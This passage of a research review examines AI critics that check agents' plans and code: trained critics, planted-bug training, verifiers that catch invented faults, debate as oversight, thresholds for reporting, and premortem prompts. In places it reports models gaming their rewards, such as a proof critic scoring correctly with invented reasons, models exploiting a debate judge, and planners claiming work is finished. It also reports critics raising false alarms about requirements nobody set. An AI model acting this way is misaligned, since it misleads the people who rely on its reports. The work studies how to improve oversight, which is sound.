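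The panel can also be too strict to be practical. GPT-4o failed to produce an acceptable itinerary for about three quarters of the requests, even after ten rounds. Someone planning a holiday might prefer an itinerary that is slightly over budget to no itinerary. Refusing to go ahead is more sensible when the plan is to delete a company's files.

Models can help build the panel of checkers. The code GPT-4-Turbo wrote for the travel checkers needed only minor corrections. Kambhampati and colleagues also had a model list the kinds of checker the task needed, with light human supervision. Even the sceptics can accept this use of failure hypotheses, in which the model suggests a fault, someone turns the suggestion into a test, and the test shows whether the fault is real.

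For the file move, the test could be a short script that looks for files changed after the copying began. If the model's hypothesis is wrong, the company has lost only the time spent writing and running the script.

A fault will still have no checker if neither the model nor a person thinks of it. The travel benchmark is a weak test of whether models can think of faults themselves, because its designers had already decided what could go wrong.

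## The view that criticism should come from a separate critic

A critic might learn from earlier failed plans which faults to look for. Developers usually can't retrain a commercial model such as Claude on one company's work, but they can record its failures and train a smaller model to predict them. If earlier file moves had lost overnight edits, the smaller model would probably flag that risk without a checklist.

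Two further arguments support using a separate critic. Developers can reward a critic solely for finding faults, while a planner rewarded for finished work may gain by declaring the work finished. A separate critic can also read the plan without seeing the planner's reasoning, so it may be less likely to accept a bad step for the same bad reason the planner did.

### How far ahead a critic should look

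Wang and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Amazon (a different group from the one behind PreFlect) built the Pitfall Anticipation World Model (PAWM), a critic for agents. A world model predicts what an action will lead to. At each step of carrying out a plan, the agent proposes an action, the critic forecasts the consequences, and the agent keeps the action or chooses another.

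The researchers first ran a pilot to find out how far ahead the forecast should go. The agent was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the critic was a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-27B, which they trained on records of the agent's runs. They used two tests: ScienceWorld, a simulated house where the agent carries out school science experiments, and WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on simulated websites.

| What the critic forecast | ScienceWorld | WebArena-Lite |
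|---|---|---|
| Nothing (agent alone) | 54.6% | 72.7% |
| The next observation | 58.5% | 73.1% |
| Events up to the next subgoal | 66.7% | 74.1% |
| The whole remaining task | 65.6% | 71.1% |

Forecasting only the next observation helped little, perhaps because a single step rarely reveals a problem. Forecasts up to the next subgoal did best on both tests, but on ScienceWorld they beat the longest forecasts by only about one point, which is within the normal variation between runs. The evidence for stopping at a subgoal comes mostly from WebArena-Lite, where errors in the longest forecasts may have misled an agent that was already doing well.

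Most of the guidance didn't change what the agent did. The researchers compared a sample of 400 forecasts that had led the agent to change its action with 400 that had not. In the first group, 76.8% warned of a pitfall, compared with 29.0% in the second. The agent's instructions partly explain the difference, because they told it to pick a better action if the forecast showed that its own would fail. The comparison can't show whether the changes were improvements.

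In a further test, the researchers passed on only the forecasts that warned of a pitfall. On ScienceWorld, the agent succeeded 65.2% of the time, nearly as often as with all the guidance, and needed 26.7 model calls per task instead of 36.5. On WebArena-Lite, it succeeded 72.9% of the time, hardly more often than it did alone. But the complete guidance had added only 1.4 points there, so there was little benefit to preserve.

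### Learning from failed and successful runs

After the pilot, the researchers trained PAWM to give only warnings. If it predicts no pitfall, it outputs "pass" and the agent goes ahead without seeing a comment. If it predicts one, it describes what would go wrong, and the agent decides what to do.

One sample warning in PAWM's instructions concerns an agent that needs the substance tin but is about to "focus on" a tin cup. Focusing irreversibly marks the cup as the agent's chosen target, so the agent would fail the task. Another concerns a sales report whose period is still set to "Day" although the dates span a month, so the table would probably come back empty. Both warnings include a cause and a consequence, as a useful failure hypothesis should.

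Training has two stages. In the first, the agent attempts each training task three times. Claude Sonnet 4.5, now working as an annotator, compares failed attempts with successful ones, finds the step where they diverge and writes a warning for it. It labels the other steps "pass". If all three attempts failed, the researchers give the agent the correct guidance and use the resulting success for the comparison. If all three succeeded, the annotator looks for unnecessary detours.

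The annotator has access to the outcome of each run, but PAWM won't have this information when it has to give a warning. The researchers therefore told the annotator to rely only on what the agent had observed by that step. They also removed many of the "pass" examples, because training on the original mix produced a critic that gave warnings at just 3.2% of steps on ScienceWorld. Even that critic raised the agent's success rate to 67.2%. The best mix produced warnings at 26.4% of steps and a success rate of 72.3%, so most of the first stage's gain came from a few well-placed warnings.

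The second stage rewards PAWM for the agent's success. Eight copies of the agent attempt each training task with PAWM's help. Training then makes the warnings from the more successful attempts more likely and those from the less successful ones less likely. This discourages warnings that looked sensible to the annotator but didn't help. But a pointless warning gets the same credit as a vital one if both occurred in a successful run.

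| Help given to the agent | ScienceWorld | WebArena-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6% | 72.7% |
| Record of a similar successful run | 70.2% | 73.3% |
| Advice from a trained model before the task | 69.2% | 74.3% |
| PAWM after the first stage | 71.4% | 75.0% |
| PAWM after both stages | 78.9% | 80.4% |

PAWM also improved four other agents, including Claude Opus 4.5 and the open model Kimi K2.5, without further training, so what it learned is not specific to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

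The result may be specific to the tasks PAWM was trained on, however. The ScienceWorld test used the same 30 types of experiment as the training, with different details, and PAWM had a separate version for each of the two environments. The results support training a critic for work that a company does repeatedly, but they provide little evidence about new kinds of plans. Wang and colleagues measured the agent's success but not the accuracy of the warnings, so PAWM's rate of false alarms is unknown.

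### CriticGPT and planted bugs

OpenAI also trained a critic on failures in 2024, but paid people to create them. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviews code. Contractors took code that ChatGPT had written, inserted subtle bugs, and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. OpenAI also asked them to check that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three tries. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT to write the kind they ranked highly.

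Planting a bug in a program makes critiques of it easier to judge, because a rater who knows about the bug can check whether a critique mentions it. Without knowing what is wrong with the program, a rater may prefer whichever critique sounds better.

Raters preferred model critiques of the planted bugs to those of human contractors more than 80% of the time, and CriticGPT caught many more of the bugs. The contractors were a reasonable comparison, with a median of five years' experience in Python and about 50 minutes spent on each critique. On natural errors the preference was 63%. (McAleese and colleagues give this as a preference over human critiques, while OpenAI's announcement gives it as CriticGPT's advantage over ChatGPT.)

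OpenAI also tested CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which weren't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, people who reviewed the answer with its critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers. This comparison makes CriticGPT look better than it is, because the 24% covers only answers in which it reported a problem. Still, it found serious faults that the first contractor had missed. The other 76% of its reports were false or about something less serious.

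CriticGPT still invented bugs, and its longer critiques contained more invented bugs as well as more real ones. OpenAI therefore tested teams in which a contractor edited CriticGPT's critique. The contractors often deleted comments and less often added their own. These teams wrote more thorough critiques than people working alone, and invented fewer bugs than CriticGPT did alone. The Decoder reports that the team outperformed the unaided person in 60% of cases. Someone reviewing a plan would probably find it easier to delete false alarms than to think of every fault.

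McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that planted bugs differ from the mistakes models make naturally, and they suggested training a model to insert more realistic bugs. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) trains a model to insert bugs of intermediate difficulty. The bug-writing model earns a reward if a repair model fixes its bug in only some attempts, and a penalty if the repair model always or never fixes it. The bugs can therefore get harder as the repair model improves.

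### Checking whether reported faults are real

A critic can also learn to invent faults because its training rewards invented faults. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, found this problem in a critic for mathematical proofs. The critic lists a proof's faults and then scores the proof 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor errors and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. At first, the critic's reward depended on how close its score was to an expert's. If a proof deserved 0.5, a critic that invented a small error and gave 0.5 received the same reward as one that found the real error.

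Shao and colleagues closed this loophole with a second model that checks the criticism. Experts rated the accuracy of the critic's reports, and the researchers trained a "meta-verifier" to predict these ratings. They multiplied the critic's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score with an invented reason now received little or no reward.

The average quality of the critic's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier also supplied these ratings, so some of the improvement may come from the critic learning what the meta-verifier rates highly.

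Checking a reported fault is easier than finding one, because the report shows where to look. Shao and colleagues used this to replace most of the experts' work. The critic reviewed each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked the faults it reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed none of them, the proof counted as correct. This process replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and the researchers found that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

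With software, running the code can replace a second opinion. *ExecCritic* (2026) trains a model to turn a reported bug into a test, and rewards tests that distinguish correct repairs from incorrect ones. The similarly named *ExecuCritic* (2026) grounds its critic in the results of running the code. Compared with training the coding model alone, it reduced crashes and similar runtime errors by 28%, and errors in using outside libraries by 34%. In *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026), the critic works in a copy of the agent's environment, with instructions to read whatever it needs but change nothing. For the file move, such a critic could check the modification times itself before reporting that the copies were out of date.

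### Debate as a test of a criticism

Some criticisms can't be tested by running anything. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. One model could argue that the file move will lose overnight edits, and the other that staff can't edit files after ten o'clock. The judge may know little about servers, but can see whether either side can answer the other's best point.

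The latest results come from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), in which people chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still only moderately better than the 50% expected from guessing. When just one model argued for an answer and the judge could question it, accuracy didn't improve.

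Debate had mixed effects on model judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although this drop could be due to chance. So a developer who uses a model to judge debates about a plan can't assume debate will help. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also cites earlier tests of four oversight methods. In those tests, debate did best, but every method worked less well as the system under review grew stronger.

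Debate can also be used to train models. Carro and colleagues cite one experiment in which this training made models less likely to game their grading, and another in which it improved their mathematics but also taught them to exploit the judge. All these experiments test claims and answers, and a prediction about a plan may be harder to settle because the outcome isn't known yet.

### How sure a critic should be before it reports a fault

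Even with good evidence, a critic will often be unsure whether a fault is real. Suppose that a confirmed fault earns it 1 point, a false alarm costs it *c* points, and silence earns nothing. If the fault is real with probability *p*, a report earns on average

*p* − *c*(1 − *p*).

This is more than zero when *p*(1 + *c*) is greater than *c*, so the critic should report the fault when

*p* > *c*/(1 + *c*).

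If *c* = 1, the threshold is 50%. If *c* = 4, it is 80%.

In the file move, suppose a critic thinks the agent has a 90% chance of losing overnight edits, a 60% chance of losing access permissions, and a 30% chance of running out of space on the new server. With *c* = 1, the critic should report the first two. With *c* = 4, it should report only the lost edits, because reporting the permissions would score an average of 0.6 − 4 × 0.4 = −1 point.

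The right value of *c* depends on the effect of a false alarm. If a planner revises every plan the critic flags, *c* is the share of flagged sound plans that the planner breaks divided by the share of flagged bad plans that it repairs. For the planner that worked with critics A and B, *c* was 0.4.

Some agents cope much less well with interruptions. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested a critic that predicts failure while an agent works, then either undoes the agent's last action or warns that failure is likely. In a pilot on simulated household tasks, these interventions rescued about 12% of the runs that would have failed and ruined about 56% of those that would have succeeded. That makes *c* about 4.7 and the threshold 82%. The agent failed 89% of the time on its own, so the rule predicted a small benefit from intervening. In the full test, the best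 warnings raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%.

On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, the same critic reduced another agent's success rate from 64% to at most 38.5%. Across the agents, when comparing a run that would fail with one that would succeed, the critic rated the failing run as riskier about 94% of the time, so inaccurate predictions weren't the main problem. But its warnings didn't identify what was wrong, so the agent had to guess what to change. PAWM's explanations may be one reason its warnings helped more, though the two critics also differed in many other ways.

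The time a person spends checking a report also matters. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's successor to CriticGPT, which reviews changes to whole software projects. The paper's formula takes the expected benefit of a report and subtracts the effort of checking it and the expected damage from a false alarm. If checking takes effort *v*, the threshold rises to (*c* + *v*)/(1 + *c*), which is 84% when *c* = 4 and *v* = 0.2. OpenAI chose to miss some bugs to reduce false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy reviewer. Developers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments.

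Penalizing missed failures lowers the threshold for reporting. If the critic loses *m* points for not reporting a real fault, it should report when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c* + *m*), ignoring the effort of checking. For a step that deletes the only copy of a company's accounts, *m* might be 15. With *c* = 4, the threshold would be 20%.

Developers set such thresholds when they choose a training reward, whether or not they calculate them. *SWE-Critix* (2026) gives its critic of coding agents +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for an incorrect one, which implies a threshold of 50%. But the reward depends only on the verdict, so the critic could get it with an invented reason, as the proof critic did. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) gives a bug-finding model 0.3 for calling any program correct, even a faulty one, and a larger reward for an input that makes a faulty program fail. If the larger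 reward is 1, the model gains by looking for such an input only when its chance of finding one is above 30%. If the larger reward is 0.5, that chance must be above 60%, so the model will approve more programs it suspects are faulty.

### Separateness or training?

A separate critic usually differs from the planner in several ways at once. It starts with a fresh view of the work, it may be a different model, and it has often had special training. Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Steer, Don't Solve*, provide the best comparison of an untrained critic with a trained one. Their critic, a small model called Qwen3-4B, advises coding agents every five or ten steps. They trained it on critiques by Claude Opus 4.6, and then on pairs of better and worse critiques. The agents had to fix 500 real software problems:

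| Coding agent | No critic | Untrained critic | Trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8% | 10.2% | 14.4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0% | 20.2% | 26.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0% | 6.8% | 14.8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6% | 29.8% | 35.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4% | 16.8% | 34.8% |
| o3-mini | 19.0% | 20.4% | 28.2% |

On average, the untrained critic added 1.9 points and the trained one 10.2. Adding a second model therefore accounts for about 19% of the gain, and training it accounts for the rest. Training has to correct faults like those of Qwen3-8B, an untrained critic of the next size up. When it reported an error, it nearly always objected that the agent hadn't verified its work. About 19% of its outputs contained commands with no basis in what the agent had done.

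The 19% applies only to a weak critic, however. Claude Opus 4.6 had no special training as a critic, yet its advice raised Qwen3-32B's score from 8.8% to 26.8%, well above the trained critic's 14.4%. In training, the small critic presumably learned some of Claude's knowledge of software as well as how to criticise. A strong critic can also end up doing the agent's work. When Gandhi and colleagues let Claude suggest specific code, the score rose to 40.6%, but the agent often copied the suggestions.

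PAWM's gain can be split differently because one of the comparisons had no critic. A record of a similar successful run produced 64% of the gain on ScienceWorld but only 8% on WebArena-Lite, so most of the benefit on ScienceWorld was available from good records without a critic. On WebArena-Lite, PAWM's second stage of training produced 70% of the gain. Wang and colleagues didn't test an untrained critic, so the results don't show how much a second model would have added by itself.

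CriticGPT's performance also depended heavily on its training. McAleese and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much initial training to miss as few planted bugs as CriticGPT did. Versions of CriticGPT that had learned only from unaltered code did far worse.

Hiding the planner's reasoning seems to matter much less. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) reported that a model finds more errors in its own work when it reviews that work in a new session, without the conversation that produced it. A later paper, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), reanalysed that experiment after excluding some unreliable records. A score combining precision and recall was 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the old one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. PAWM reads the agent's earlier thoughts along with its actions, so it doesn't hide the reasoning.

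Song also tested whether the second reviewer should be a different model. Claude Opus 4.6 had written 30 pieces of code and text containing 150 planted errors. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of these errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, scored slightly lower than Claude reviewing its own work. A different model can help if it finds errors that the planner and its copies miss, but a weak one may not be worth using.

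DeepSeekMath-V2 is the strongest evidence that a finished system doesn't need a separate critic. At first, the model that wrote the proofs tended to call them correct even when a separate critic easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues then trained it to write a proof and assess it. The proof's score made up 76% of the reward, and the accuracy of the assessment 24%. A model that wrote a worthless proof could still earn a reward of 0.24 by assessing it accurately, but earned nothing if it called the proof perfect. The final model both wrote and checked its proofs, and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90.

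The separate critic was still essential during training because its rewards taught the model to assess its own work honestly. Similarly, OpenAI's code reviewer uses the same underlying model that writes the code, but the model learns reviewing as a separate task. Separate training therefore seems to matter more than having a separate model during review.

Separation also has a drawback, because the planner has to understand the criticism and act on it. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes a system in which one model reviewed training scripts and another revised them. In one series of runs, the reviewer sent unreadable output 14 times in a row, and the reviser reintroduced the same forbidden file operation six times. The developers replaced the reviewer with a model that rewrites faulty code directly, and it corrected 14 hidden bugs in its first deployment.

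## Does assuming failure help a model as it helps people?

A developer without a checker or trained critic can still change how they ask a model for criticism. A premortem is easy to try, since it only takes one sentence telling the model that its plan has failed. Experiments with similar wordings suggest that models then report more faults, but that many of the extra ones aren't real. None of these experiments gave models a true premortem on a plan and then compared their answers with how the plan turned out.

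### What the human explanations would mean for a model

According to one explanation, a premortem works because people think of more reasons for an event when they treat it as certain. Assuming failure at least rules out the reply "everything looks good", so it should help a model that stops looking for problems too soon.

But the assumption gives no clue about which fault is real. Suppose a model thinks that the file move has a 20% chance of losing overnight edits, a 5% chance of running out of space and a 5% chance of losing access permissions. If the move can fail only in these ways, and only one at a time, its chance of failure is 30%. Once the model assumes failure, the probability of each cause becomes

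*P*(cause | failure) = *P*(cause) / *P*(failure).

Lost edits rise to 67% and the other two causes to 17% each. The order of the causes stays the same, because the model divides every probability by 0.3. But lost edits would pass a 50% threshold for reporting a fault, although their real probability is still 20%. A premortem can therefore improve the list only by making the model search further and find causes it had missed. A developer who wants to know how likely a cause is should ask again without the assumption.

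Another explanation is that a premortem encourages candour. A model has no colleagues to offend, but developers train models partly on people's ratings, and people may prefer agreement. Loweimi and colleagues warn that assistants may make weak plans "feel stronger than they are" because their developers designed them to be helpful. Telling such a model that the plan failed could make it more likely to criticise the plan. But the model may also invent a reason for the failure, because the user plainly expects one. If a lack of candour is the problem, telling the model that a stranger wrote the plan should work about as well as a premortem.

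Sincerity matters in devil's advocacy because people discount objections from someone who is playing a role. A model revising a plan might also discount them, because it learned from text in which people do. But a developer can easily avoid this by leaving the words "devil's advocate" out when passing on the objections.

### Four prompts for one plan

The table shows hypothetical model answers to four prompts about the file move. One version of the plan has the original fault. In the other, the agent blocks all edits until the move is finished.

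| Prompt | Plan that will lose overnight edits | Plan that blocks edits |
|---|---|---|
| "Is this plan good?" | Yes. Checking the number of files is a sensible safeguard. | Yes. |
| "What might go wrong?" | The network could drop, the new server could fill up, or files could change during the copy. | The network could drop, or the new server could fill up. |
| "This plan failed. Explain why." | Staff edited files that the agent had already copied. The count still matched, so the agent deleted the newer versions. | The copy stopped halfway, and the agent deleted the originals. |
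| "Find the bug." | Step three compares the number of files, not their contents. | Step two copies the files without encrypting them. |

A model asked whether its plan is good can approve it without looking for a cause of failure. If asked what might go wrong, it lists the real fault among others without singling it out. When it assumes the plan has failed, it has to explain how a cause led to that failure, which is much closer to a useful failure hypothesis.

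Telling the model to assume the sound plan failed, or asking it for the bug, causes false alarms because the plan has no flaw to report. The file count would have revealed an incomplete copy, and nobody asked for encryption. A fair test of a premortem therefore has to include sound plans.

A developer could also ask for a causal story without assuming failure: "If this plan will fail, explain how. If it won't, say so." The prompt in Wang and colleagues' PreFlect leaves some room for the model to answer that the plan won't fail, since it limits the model to at most two errors, and only ones that will actually cause failure.

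### Agents' forecasts of their own success

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, compared forecasts that agents made before, during and after 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software problems. For each task, one agent wrote a patch (a set of changes to the code), and another agent using the same model estimated the chance of success. The estimating agent could read the files but couldn't run tests.

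Before the work began, the forecasting agent saw only the task and the existing code. Afterwards it reviewed the finished patch, with either an ordinary prompt or one that told it to look for bugs before giving an estimate. The average forecasts were:

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Forecast before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
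| Ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Bug-finding review | 61% | 62% | 47% |

The bug-finding prompt brought every model's average estimate closer to its actual success rate. But an agent could get the average exactly right by giving the same estimate for every task, which wouldn't help tell good patches from bad ones. A better measure is how often the agent gives a successful patch a higher estimate than a failed one. Guessing would score 50%. When the bug-finding review replaced the ordinary one, GPT's score fell from 58% to 55%, while Gemini's rose from 51% to 57% and Claude's from 55% to 64%.

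The bug-finding prompt lowered GPT's estimates by 11 points for patches that worked and 12 for patches that failed, so its forecasts became more pessimistic but no better at telling the two apart. A simple statistical correction to GPT's ordinary forecasts made them far more accurate on average than the prompt did. Gemini's estimates fell by 5 points for working patches and 18 for failed ones, and Claude's fell by 8 and 16. A useful critic should lower its estimates more for failed patches, as both models did, but with 100 tasks, either model's difference could be due to chance.

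The bug-finding agents also did more work, averaging 23.4 steps and $0.52 per patch, compared with 12.7 steps and $0.23 for the ordinary review. Any real improvement may have come from the extra checking rather than the change of aim.

The extra scrutiny clearly helped in one case, a failed patch that added a book identifier to the fields a library website fetches. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer noticed that a later function would leave the identifier out of the results, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

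The forecasts made before the work ranked the tasks at least as well as the ordinary reviews, although the agents had less information. These differences could also be due to chance. On a task involving a web browser's dark mode, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success and listed uncertainty about the exact name of a setting as the biggest risk. After reading a plausible patch, the reviewer raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed. A detailed plan might make a model overconfident in the same way, so it may be worth asking for failure hypotheses before the model writes the plan.

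Doubts that appeared during the work were much less useful. Claude's average forecast of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at the three-quarter point, which was below its actual success rate. It fell slightly more on tasks that Claude went on to complete.

Kaddour and colleagues tested the bug-finding prompt only on reviews of finished patches, so its effect on reviews of plans may differ.

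### How wording leads models to invent faults

In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) had eight models judge 435 pieces of code with a security flaw and 435 counterparts without one, changing only the text around the code. In one comparison, the prompt asked the models either to verify that the code followed security guidelines or to identify potential violations. Asking for violations made the models flag 20 percentage points more of the flawed code on average, but also 18 points more of the sound code.

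For GPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, false alarms rose by more than correct flags. Claude flagged about 73 more pieces of flawed code and 102 more pieces of sound code, so 42% of its extra flags were correct. If it had chosen them at random, about 50% would have been correct. Even 42% is generous, because models often changed their verdict to "vulnerable" without identifying the actual flaw.

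The closest match to a premortem was a prompt stating that an automated analysis had already marked the code as vulnerable. With this prompt, Claude flagged 28 percentage points more of the flawed code and 32 points more of the sound code than with a prompt stating that the analysis had marked the code as safe. GPT 5.2 flagged 9 points less of the flawed code and 11 points less of the sound code. Models evidently differ in whether they accept such a statement, so a premortem that makes one model more critical could make another less critical.

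Some models also seem to defer to senior people. The share of flawed code that five open models flagged was 18 points lower on average when the prompt attributed the code to a principal security engineer instead of a newly hired junior developer. The models may be reasonably inferring that experienced engineers write safer code, rather than holding back criticism. GPT 5.2 flagged slightly more of the senior engineer's code, and Claude showed no clear difference. If a premortem works by overcoming deference, it may do little for these two models.

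Warning the models that a missed flaw could cause a security breach barely changed their detection rate compared with a neutral prompt, but telling them that approving safe code would prevent delays lowered it by 25 points. Developers may therefore gain more by removing reassuring language than by describing a disaster.

These results come from a task the models were bad at. In the tests that varied the author, only 49% to 55% of flags were correct, about what random flagging would achieve, since half the code was flawed. The researchers also limited explanations to ten words. A premortem might work better on plans whose faults the model can find by searching longer.

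Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found that even asking for an explanation can increase false alarms. They asked models whether programs met their requirements. The simplest prompt asked only for a yes or no, while the fullest also asked the model to explain and fix any fault it reported. On one standard set of problems, Claude 4.5 Sonnet rejected 26% of correct programs with the simplest prompt and 36% with the fullest. GPT-4o's rate rose from 26% to 73%.

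On a larger set, GPT-4o's false alarms rose from 184 to 451, while its missed failures fell from 19 to almost none. That is at least 14 extra false alarms for each missed failure avoided. Across all the models, nearly half the false alarms were about supposed errors in the program's logic, often with no example to demonstrate them. Another 14% were based on a requirement that nobody had stated, like the encryption in the file move.

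Jin and Chen prompted the model to give its verdict before its explanation, so writing the explanation couldn't help it reach the verdict. Bohnet and colleagues' results with block stacking suggest that a critic that works through each step before giving a verdict may not have this problem.

An invented fault does more damage if the planner believes it. *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026) tested coding models with a faulty program and an instruction that confidently placed the fault in the wrong part of the code. It concludes that models obey such instructions blindly and can damage the code beyond recovery. A premortem also states its diagnosis as a fact, so a developer should have the planner confirm the fault before changing anything. Older models abandoned correct answers even when the prompt named no specific fault. GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions halved when Huang and colleagues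 asked it to review its answers for problems.

### Tests of premortem prompts

The most direct test of a premortem prompt measured forecasts of world events. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tried 38 prompts on 100 questions, such as whether X would declare bankruptcy in 2024. They used the Brier score, the squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. Always answering 50% gives 0.25, and the four models averaged between 0.21 and 0.23.

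The premortem improved the score by 0.008 compared with a plain request for a forecast, which could easily be due to chance. Listing pros and cons improved it by 0.009. In a second study, which included OpenAI's early reasoning models, a premortem combined with another scenario exercise made no significant difference either.

This is only a partial test of a premortem. The researchers told the model to imagine that the event had definitely happened and explain why, then to imagine that it hadn't and explain that too. Considering both outcomes is sensible for a forecast, but a premortem assumes only failure. The researchers also scored the forecasts, not the reasons, and a model could think of a good reason without changing its forecast much.

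*InvThink* (2025) calls its method premortem reasoning, but the method has a model list possible harms and safeguards before answering, which is closer to asking what might go wrong than to assuming failure. *SIMMER*'s foresight prompt, which reduced failures in the simulated kitchen, didn't ask the model to assume failure either.

In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can predict what their conclusions will depend on. A crux here is a question on which a model's separate forecasts disagree and whose answer could change the conclusion. The researchers first asked a model to predict the cruxes of a forecast, then generated many forecasts and looked for the questions on which they disagreed.

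A model predicted cruxes for 15 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, using eleven prompts that included a premortem. After similar cruxes were grouped together, 40% of the groups contained both predicted and actual ones. Randomly shuffling the labels would have given 71%. The model hadn't seen the web searches behind the forecasts, which may explain some of the gap. But in a test on 59 basketball games, where it had the same reports as the forecasting model, the overlap was only 13%, compared with 39% for a random shuffle. For one game, it predicted that free throws would matter, while the forecasts disagreed about how often one team had forced its opponents to lose the ball.

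This suggests that, instead of running a premortem, a developer could have the model write several plans and look at where they disagree. If one plan for the file move blocks edits and another doesn't, the developer knows to ask whether staff edit files overnight. But the plans can agree and all be wrong, and Reber and colleagues leave open whether their method works on plans.

Loweimi and colleagues also recommend steelmanning to improve a premortem. The model restates the plan in its strongest fair form before assuming that it has failed. Without this step, they argue, the model may find faults that the plan doesn't have. But they warn that the model may quietly repair the plan while restating it. In the file move, it might add that staff stop editing at six o'clock, which would hide the fault the premortem should find. They therefore tell the model to use only what the plan supports and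 to list any repairs separately. The advice is sensible, but their tutorial doesn't test it, and they write that general principles such as steelmanning and premortems "are not evidence that it works".

### Models as devil's advocates for people

A model's objections might help people even if they don't help another model. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) had 120 small groups predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each group saw a prediction from an AI system that was often wrong. GPT-3.5, a separate model, argued against that prediction in some groups and against the majority of the group in others. It either raised objections once at the start or replied throughout the discussion.

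Of the four versions, only the one that argued against the AI prediction and kept replying made groups significantly more accurate. The evidence is weak (*p* = 0.047, with four versions tested). People in these groups also rated their own performance and teamwork lowest, much as the human groups that used conflict methods were often less satisfied.

Chiang and colleagues hoped that a model could avoid the insincerity of a human devil's advocate. But they told participants that the model was a devil's advocate, and it opposed the prediction whether or not the prediction was right. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would respond better to a model whose objections seemed sincere.

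A model can also make it easier for people to speak up. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior member of a group said that the model's objections made them feel less alone in disagreeing. Another junior member doubted that it was worth the effort if the decision stayed the same.

Two larger experiments used hidden-profile tasks, in which each group member knows something the others don't. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) assigned 281 groups to one of four conditions: no facilitator, a single message asking people to share information, a human facilitator, or a GPT-4o facilitator. GPT-4o got people to share more information, but neither it nor the human facilitator significantly improved the groups' decisions. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) had better results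 with GPT-5, which summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members to contribute and played devil's advocate when a group seemed to agree too quickly. The share of groups that unanimously chose the best job candidate rose from 33% to 57%.

GPT-5 hadn't seen the candidates' ratings, so it couldn't have worked out the answer itself. It helped people use what they already knew. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from devil's advocacy.

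### An experiment that would settle the question

Researchers could start with several hundred plans, some sound and some faulty, whose results they can observe. The same model would criticise every plan using each of the four prompts from the file-move example, with the same information, computing budget and limit on the number of faults it could report. The researchers would then run every plan unchanged and record what went wrong. Judges who didn't know which prompt had produced each reported fault would decide whether it matched the recorded cause.

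The model should also estimate the probability of each fault without assuming failure. The researchers could then compare the same number of reported faults from each prompt, taking the most probable first. The premortem would have improved the criticism if it found more real faults in this comparison. If it found more only when it also reported more faults overall, it would just have lowered the model's threshold for reporting a fault.

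Two further prompts would help explain any improvement. "This plan will certainly fail" would test whether certainty alone produces the improvement, without an imagined future. "A stranger wrote this plan" would test whether the model had been trying to please its user. Finally, the planner would revise its plans using each set of criticisms, and the researchers would run the revised plans to see which prompt led to the fewest failures.

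The experiment would need to be fairly large. If the model named the true cause of 40% of failures with an ordinary prompt and 50% with a premortem, researchers would need nearly 400 failed plans per prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That figure assumes separate plans for each prompt. Using the same plans for every prompt should reduce it, but Kaddour and colleagues had only 65 to 78 failures per model.

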